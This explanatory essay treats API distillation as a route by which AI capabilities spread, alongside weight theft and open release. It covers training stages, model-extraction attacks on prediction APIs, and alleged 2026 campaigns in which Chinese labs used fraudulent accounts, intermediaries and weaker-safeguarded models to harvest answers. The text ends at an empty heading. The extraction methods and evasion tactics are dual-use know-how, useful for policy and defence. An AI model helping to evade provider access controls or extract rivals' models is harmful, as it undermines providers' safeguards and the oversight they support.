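# API Distillation as a Route of AI Proliferation, Beside Weight Theft and Open Release

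## What API distillation is and how it differs from theft and release

API distillation means training one AI model on the answers that another company's model gives through its paid interface. It matters for the spread of advanced AI because it doesn't require a security failure. A developer can protect every copy of its model and still sell a rival the answers used to train a competing one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), points out that American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes against disloyal insiders, but that distillation bypasses both because the distiller never touches the copies of the model that these measures protect.

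They protect the model's weights. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. A mid-sized model has tens of billions of weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it as they like.

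The model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. At each step it scores every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most commercial customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. The provider charges for use and runs the model on its own computers, so the customer receives the model's text but not its weights. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through an API or the provider's own apps.

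An AI developer's capabilities can spread to others through theft, open release or distillation. A thief who copies the weights has the same model as the developer and needs only the hardware to run it. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers cannot recall these open-weight models, and that users can more easily remove the safeguards and can run the models unmonitored.

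In distillation, the distiller collects answers from one model, the teacher, and uses them to train another, the student. This transfers no weights. The student has its own weights and often a different design, and it imitates only the teacher behaviour that the distiller's prompts happened to bring out and that it was able to learn.

API distillation raises three questions for anyone who wants to control the spread of AI capabilities. How much does selling access undermine secrecy, even when the weights are well secured? How much of the teacher's capability does the student get? And does distillation weaken the case against publishing weights, since the capability gets out anyway, or strengthen it, since an open-weight student can give everyone else a closed model's abilities?

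### How a language model is made

Answers bought through an API are much more useful at some stages of training than at others. The Olmo 3 models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, are a convenient example of these stages because the institute published the data and code for every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and other crawled sources, along with academic papers. Mid-training uses the same method on a smaller, more selective collection. For Olmo 3, the team chose 100 billion tokens to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens trained the model to handle long documents.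 The result is a base model, which holds a lot of knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model pairs of prompts and good responses, and the model learns to predict the responses token by token. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the earlier Olmo 2 models, describes the aim as teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers well. Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, a checker confirms which attempts succeeded (for example, whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests), and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *The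 Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, found that generating these attempts took more time and power than updating the weights afterwards.

The 32-billion-weight reasoning version took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the specialised chips developers use to train models. Pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage took about 47 days, and post-training took nine. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per GPU-hour and excluding any research that might have lengthened the timeline. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

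A distiller would most obviously use bought answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs prompts paired with good responses, the kind of data an API provides. CNAS lists other uses, including cleaning data for earlier training stages and having the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. SFT uses far less data than pretraining. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, puts the model's SFT dataset at 20 billion tokens, about a third of one per cent of its pretraining text. A distiller who buys SFT data still needs a base model to train, and must either pretrain one or download one that somebody else has released.

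### From model compression to model extraction

The technique began as a way to save money on one's own models. In 2006 Rich Caruana's group trained small networks to mimic large ensembles, which are collections of models whose combined predictions are accurate but take a lot of computation. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) recounts the method, which the group called model compression. The group passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, recorded its scores and trained the small network on them. The small network had a thousandth of the parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) and was often just as accurate.

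Oddly, the same small network often could not reach that accuracy when it learned from the original data. Ba and Caruana showed this effect in speech recognition. They replaced the correct labels on 1.1 million training examples with a strong ensemble's scores. A simple network with about 12 million parameters misidentified 23.1% of speech sounds when trained on the true labels, while a network of about the same size misidentified 21.6% when trained on the ensemble's scores. The scores were better training material than the true labels, partly because a good teacher model smooths over mistakes and needless complications in the data.

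Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that people tend to equate the knowledge in a trained model with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move into a model with a different structure. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. If the knowledge lies in the mapping, then an API provider sells samples of the knowledge itself, and securing the parameters protects only one form of it.

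Their method used "soft targets", the probabilities that a teacher assigns to all possible answers, including the wrong ones. A teacher might give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. A student trained on both probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74.

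In a second experiment, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, although it had never trained on one. The probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits evidently carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. A student can therefore learn more than its examples directly show, at least when it trains on the teacher's full probabilities.

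All of this assumed that teacher and student had the same owner. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied the case where the owners are different. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had begun to offer cloud prediction services, and some let a model's owner charge for each query while keeping the model confidential. Tramèr and colleagues saw a tension between these two aims, and set out to copy such models using only queries.

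School algebra is enough to copy the simplest type of model, a logistic regression. It takes an input **x** with *d* features and returns a confidence *f*(**x**) = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)), where the *d* numbers in **w** and the constant β are secret. Rearranging gives ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = **w**·**x** + β, so each query yields one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for them all. On Amazon's service, copying a model that recognised digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Decision trees need a different attack, which searches for the tree's branches. The largest tree on the BigML service took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. BigML's minimum charge ran from ten cents to five dollars per thousand queries, depending on the subscription, so those queries would cost between about 40 cents and 20 dollars. The copies agreed with the originals on every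 input tested, though the researchers had trained the originals in their own accounts to stand in for victims' models.

The natural defence is to withhold the confidence values and return only the answer. Tramèr and colleagues also tested their attack against this defence. It needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model the copies still matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs. Two years later *PRADA* (2018), a paper on detecting such attacks, described the general difficulty that a provider may secure a model against physical theft but has to keep the prediction API open.

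An attacker who queries a model this small can sometimes recover its exact parameters, which gives the same result as stealing them. But language models have billions of weights and their APIs return mostly text, so a distiller has no practical set of equations to solve and instead trains a new model that behaves similarly.

### What "distillation" means now

In the strict sense of distillation, which dates from 2015, a student model learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. For a language model, that means matching the probability of every possible next token at every step. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, which providers of closed models mostly withhold. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from such models, describes a distiller who sees only the text the teacher returns, with no access to its logits or internals. The usual method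 is then plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on that text. Engineers call this black-box distillation, as opposed to white-box distillation, in which the distiller can look inside the teacher.

The technical form of distillation from 2015 is impossible through an ordinary API, which is why Lambert says in his Interconnects essay that today's distillation is better described as synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model. The word stayed because the purpose is still to move ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. Text alone can transfer a good deal of ability. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models that learned to follow instructions from text produced by stronger models.

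The looser meaning covers many activities. Lambert calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day, and he considers most distillation rather benign because much of it uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has. Distillation is also a way to rent computing power. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer to generate synthetic data, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. A developer without such a machine can instead buy answers from an API, paying as it goes.

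Proliferation here means the spread of a capability to actors its developer did not choose. The relevant form of distillation is training a student model on text that a closed teacher model returns through its API or apps.

### Ordinary and unauthorised uses

Much distillation happens inside a single company. A developer trains a very large model, then uses it to teach smaller and cheaper versions for sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of harvesting the company's Claude models, also describes distillation as "widely used and legitimate" and gives this practice as the example. An early success of distillation was DistilBERT, a language model that researchers at Hugging Face made from Google's BERT in 2019. According to the trade publication Techzine, it was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of its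 performance.

A company can also permit others to distil its models. Techzine notes that in October 2024 OpenAI invited developers to distil its leading models through its API and gave them instructions. Open-weight models can serve as teachers too, where their licences allow it. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, counts distillation as authorised if it takes place within a company or under a permissive licence.

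Unauthorised distillation is API distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules. The major providers forbid customers to use outputs to train competing systems, and some also bar customers in certain countries, which is why the alleged campaigns involve false accounts and intermediaries. Organisations define the practice differently. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so an American start-up that broke the same terms would not count. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) stresses secrecy and industrial scale. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* stresses the lack of permission and the danger that the student model acquires a capability without its safeguards. These definitions affect any estimate of how common the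 practice is, and the organisations that wrote them have an interest in the result.

A breach of terms is also less clear-cut than the word "theft" suggests. Lambert recalls that US academics and open-model builders worried a good deal in 2022 and 2023 about the ban on competitive use. The worry faded during 2024, and he knows of no action against any of the smaller builders. A breach of terms doesn't settle the legal question either. In *Learning or Extraction?*, a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Tiwari (2026) describes a competitor that pays for its access, keeps valid accounts, respects usage limits and still obtains what makes the rival's model valuable. She considers this "not obviously illegal".

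Providers also have difficulty telling distillation from legitimate use. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method in its list of adversarial techniques has benign uses. A customer who asks for ten thousand worked solutions in mathematics may be writing a textbook, testing a product or training a competing model. The provider can't tell from a single prompt who the customer is or what they will do with the text.

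## The alleged campaigns, from DeepSeek and OpenAI to the 2026 advisory

Over many prompts, however, a provider can see who pays, which network addresses the requests come from and how thousands of accounts behave together. The accusations of unauthorised distillation rest almost entirely on records of this kind. American AI companies and the US government hold the records and have published only summaries, so outsiders have to judge the accusations by how specific they are and whether they fit publicly available facts.

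### DeepSeek's R1 and the first suspicions

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek put its training costs at about $5.6 million, while OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. The release wiped roughly $600 billion off the chipmaker Nvidia's market value in a day, according to *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* in Music Business Worldwide.

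OpenAI soon said that DeepSeek may have used its data without permission, and opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the firms under investigation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither he nor OpenAI published account records that would let others check these claims.

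Outsiders could, however, question the Chinese models themselves. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, describes a test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The team used prompts that bypassed the models' trained identity, then scored how readily each model revealed a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Anthropic's Claude. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, named OpenAI as its creator. Cheung takes this as proof that Chinese developers distilled Western models. But by 2024 the public web held many chatbot transcripts, and a model trained on them can learn to name OpenAI as its creator even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models.

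DeepSeek gave a similar explanation to the referees of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained answers from those models. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't check either this denial or OpenAI's accusation.

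### The first counts, February 2026

OpenAI raised the subject again on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models to train R1's successor. An internal review had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, who apparently used third-party routing services to hide where their requests came from. The employees had also written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and said the practice came largely from China and occasionally from Russia.

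OpenAI could observe DeepSeek's people collecting answers, but not what the company did with them afterwards. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the committee, treated their use in training as settled when he said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

In the same month Google reported a campaign aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Lawfare gives its size as 100,000 queries.

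Anthropic's disclosure of 23 February was much more detailed. Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all for exchanges with Claude: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI (the developer of the Kimi models) and over 13 million by MiniMax. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for only about one per cent of the exchanges.

Anthropic said it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through the metadata. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans.

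The content of the requests matters as much as the metadata, because two kinds of request from DeepSeek's accounts are hard to explain as ordinary office use. One had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which can produce rewards for reinforcement learning. The other asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship, and Anthropic thought this was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from such topics.

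Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller seeking the newest capabilities would do that, but so would a software company that used Claude for its own programming and wanted the better version. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the volume and pattern of the prompts, which outsiders cannot see.

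The US government took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios of the White House said that such campaigns let foreign developers appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

### Alibaba and the September threat report

On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba had no comment, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026) describes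 the campaign as the largest known "if confirmed". Anthropic also used the letter to lobby Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible.

The 28.8 million exchanges average about 26 per account per day over the 45 days. A busy programmer could easily send that many. The traffic stands out only when a provider can link the accounts, so the attribution matters more than the count.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two figures can't be added together. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million of the exchanges came after 5 June. But it may instead have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba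 after the letter.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
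| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Alibaba turned the transcripts into supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

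Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the answers for training, while DeepSeek picked out users who reached its models through outside coding tools. Some of the relayed material was sensitive. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic believes to have had links to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from cameras across Chengdu, apparently unaware that an American company was receiving it. Readers have only Anthropic's word for these claims, though the accused companies keep routing records that could confirm or refute them.

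The other campaigns used different methods. Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude to make training data. Anthropic suspects, based only on timing, that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models partly to attract the users whose sessions it needed. Most of the traffic began as the trial was ending. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic says MiniMax ran such an intermediary itself through a shell company.

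### What the counts leave out

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, largely accepts the accusations, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that Anthropic's figures are allegations that no one has independently verified, and that they cover different periods. It also notes that not every customer of a reselling service is a distiller. Anthropic itself said in February that one network of resellers mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

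Exchanges are also a poor unit of measure, because one may be a one-line reply or a long program with its reasoning, and an AI agent working on a single coding task can generate hundreds of them. The September totals also combine different activities. Most of the more than three million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days were used to clean up answers that Zhipu had already collected. Relayed customer requests became training material only if the company relaying them saved them. The counts can also miss distillation, since SenseTime's purchases would not show up as SenseTime's traffic.

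Above all, the counts can't show that the answers improved a released model. That would require training the same student model with and without the answers and comparing the results, which only the accused companies could do for their own products. Anthropic sometimes has evidence of more than access, because the laboratories also used Claude for programming. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. Such conversations could show Anthropic what happened to the answers after they left its servers, but not how much they improved the student. SCSP points out that benchmark scores can't separate gains from distillation from China's own engineering progress either.

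### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely" with the knowledge of the Chinese government. They also recommend countermeasures for American providers.

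The main new information in the 2026 advisory is a list of teacher models for each accused company, which outsiders can compare with release dates. The DeepSeek list conflicts with those dates. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly what the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5, which is also on the list, until August 2025.

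Later versions under the same names explain some of this. NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 as separate models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions an updated R1 in mid-2025 and some developers' claims that it drew on Gemini. The updated R1 could have learned from Claude 3.7 or an early Gemini 2.5, and the last versions of V3 came late enough to learn from GPT-5. But the agencies' own dates rule that out, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, all after "mid-2025". Either the period or the list must be wrong, or the agencies have combined separate episodes. The error suggests that nobody checked the passage carefully against public dates, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

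The agencies' more recent claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with other accounts. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. On 12 June, Business Today reports, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them worldwide. That left Moonshot little time to collect the data and train on it, though the final stages of training can be quick. Anthropic, which has the records, says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the case it describes is Zhipu's failed attempt. Its account of Moonshot is mostly about the older Opus models. Anthropic may know more than it published, but its report does not support the agencies' claim.

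Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Its answers hardly count as the "restricted proprietary" capabilities that the agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting.

In other places the advisory and Anthropic's report agree. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. Anthropic describes a Zhipu campaign against Opus 4.8 in June. But Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may be repeating what it told them.

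The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which suggest the companies wanted the data badly but don't show how much it contributed. Cheung, who does not defend the practice, calls the role of distillation in China's AI industry "not decisive". The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the V3 technical report, which says it covers the model's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments, so it was never an estimate of the total cost.

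### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September. A spokesperson called the accusation "baseless and without legal basis," as translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. The ministry accused Washington of applying a double standard, saying that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

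China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory "provided no evidence". This is largely fair for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agencies name the teacher models and the skills they believe the companies took, but they don't publish account data or explain how they know which student model was trained on the answers.

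The charge of a double standard has some merit too. OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, Engadget reports. But the ministry's defence of distillation as a technique doesn't address the complaint about false accounts and hidden origins. Chinese officials seem to have been more accommodating in private. An American official told Reuters that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

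### What Chinese papers and documents record

Chinese researchers have openly published many papers on distilling American models. Cheung reviewed dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026 and found several with military or police connections. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, generated eight answers to each question with OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used the results to improve a model. Members of an army unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. They reported no significant difference in the accuracy, completeness or concision of the summaries.

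These projects are modest and use old teacher models, partly because such papers appear a year or two after the work. They are good evidence that military researchers distil American models, but poor evidence about any system now in service. Most of the surveillance work that Cheung found distils Chinese models. One project, for example, shrinks a large model to run inside street cameras and identify faces in poor light. But he also cites a paper from the North University of China in which, he says, researchers distilled Claude into a classifier that could help monitor social media. His footnote for it leads to a paper on a different subject, although another note in the article seems to cite the right one.

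Some of the other papers have less to do with API distillation than Cheung's account suggests. He presents one, from the University of Science and Technology of China, as an attempt to hide distillation from the teacher model's provider. Its title describes a backdoor attack in federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model. Cheung's own note explains that distillation helps to disguise tampering with that model. This is a security problem, but it doesn't involve taking capabilities from a closed model.

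In a broader survey published in November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that the survey found distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen with 72 billion weights. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans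 to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems.

These researchers named the teacher model, the student model and often the number of examples, so others can check or repeat the work. Their disclosures are stronger evidence that the teacher's answers were used in training than a provider's traffic count is. But they cover research projects and smaller models, and they don't confirm the secret campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies allege were behind flagship products.

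The documents are also relevant to the agencies' claim about the Chinese government. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power. Reuters found no document telling companies to distil American models. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers for training.

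## How a model is trained on another model's answers

To improve a model by distillation, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher model's answers as text, filters out the bad ones, trains the student model on the rest and tests the result. The steps are the same whether the teacher is a rival's closed model or the developer's own. The most detailed public accounts come from companies that distilled their own models.

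### From prompts to a training set

The prompts determine which of the teacher's abilities the student can learn. Developers want questions hard enough to need the teacher's skill, preferably with answers that a program can check. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Yang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, describes how the team chose questions for an early stage of training. They used an older model to filter out questions that were hard to verify or that it could answer without step-by-step reasoning. They also used it to label each question by subject, to keep the mix balanced.

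Training sets have become much larger, mostly because the answers are longer. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, gives rough sizes for well-known public datasets. Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for reasoning models, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average rose from about 190 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000.

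In rejection sampling, the usual filter, the developer has the teacher answer the same question several times and keeps only the answers a checker accepts. Yang and colleagues also threw out correct answers that showed signs of guesswork, were very repetitive or mixed languages. They removed material that resembled their test questions too, because a student trained on it could score well without having improved.

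Even a correct answer may be too difficult for the student to learn from. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the teacher writes several versions of each chunk of a mathematical solution and continues from the one to which the student gives the highest probability. With a teacher of 32 billion weights, a student of 1.5 billion averaged 34.9% on five mathematics tests after this training, against 29.0% after ordinary distillation. The method scored only 29.1% without a short preliminary round of training on the teacher's solutions. To use the method through an API, a distiller would need a provider that lets customers submit the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

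In the same experiment, after the preliminary round, one student trained only on its own correct solutions, and its score rose from 18.3% to 24.3%. Some of the gain from distillation can therefore come from training on answers filtered for correctness, whoever wrote them. A developer who compares a distilled model only with the original student will overestimate the teacher's contribution.

### What each answer teaches the student

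Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from what the developer wants. In the original form of distillation, the loss compares the two models' probabilities, which a formula calculates from their logits. If *z*ᵢ is a model's logit for token *i*, the token's probability is:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The temperature, *T*, controls how even the probabilities are. At *T* = 1 they are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature brings them closer together, which gives the unlikely tokens more influence on training. If *q* stands for the teacher's softened probabilities and *p* for the student's, the loss at one position in the text is:

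loss = *T*² × Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the student gives low probability to tokens that have high probability under the teacher. Softening the probabilities weakens the training signal, and the factor *T*² compensates for this.

A distiller who receives only text doesn't know *q* and can't calculate this loss. What remains is the negative log-likelihood of the tokens the teacher wrote:

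loss = −Σₜ ln *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the teacher's answer. The loss is high when the student gives low probability to the teacher's next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss. Lambert traces the connection to a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush, who wanted a student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole answers. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so they used one high-probability answer from the teacher instead. They called this method sequence-level distillation.

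A toy example shows what the distiller loses by seeing only a sampled token instead of the teacher's full distribution. Suppose only three tokens can come next, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At temperature 1, training pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. The targets are the teacher's probabilities if the distiller has the full distribution, but with only a sampled token, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the others.

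| What the distiller receives | Push on token A | Push on token B | Push on token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Token A only (7 times in 10) | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Token B only (2 times in 10) | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Token C only (1 time in 10) | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

A student trained on the full distribution learns at once that B is a better alternative than C. If it sees only the teacher's sampled answer, and that answer is A, it learns only that A was acceptable, and training pushes B and C down equally. But the three possible samples, weighted by how often they occur, average out to exactly the same pushes as the full distribution. Text therefore carries the same information on average, but with much more noise. Ten samples would miss C altogether about 35% of the time.

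In practice a distiller rarely gets ten samples of the same position, because answers to one prompt soon diverge and every later token has a different context. The student has to learn from similar positions across many answers. A provider that withholds its model's logits makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. Training on plain text also has an advantage over matching probabilities token by token, because any student can do it. Lambert points out that matching probabilities requires teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies often don't.

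### Other jobs for the teacher

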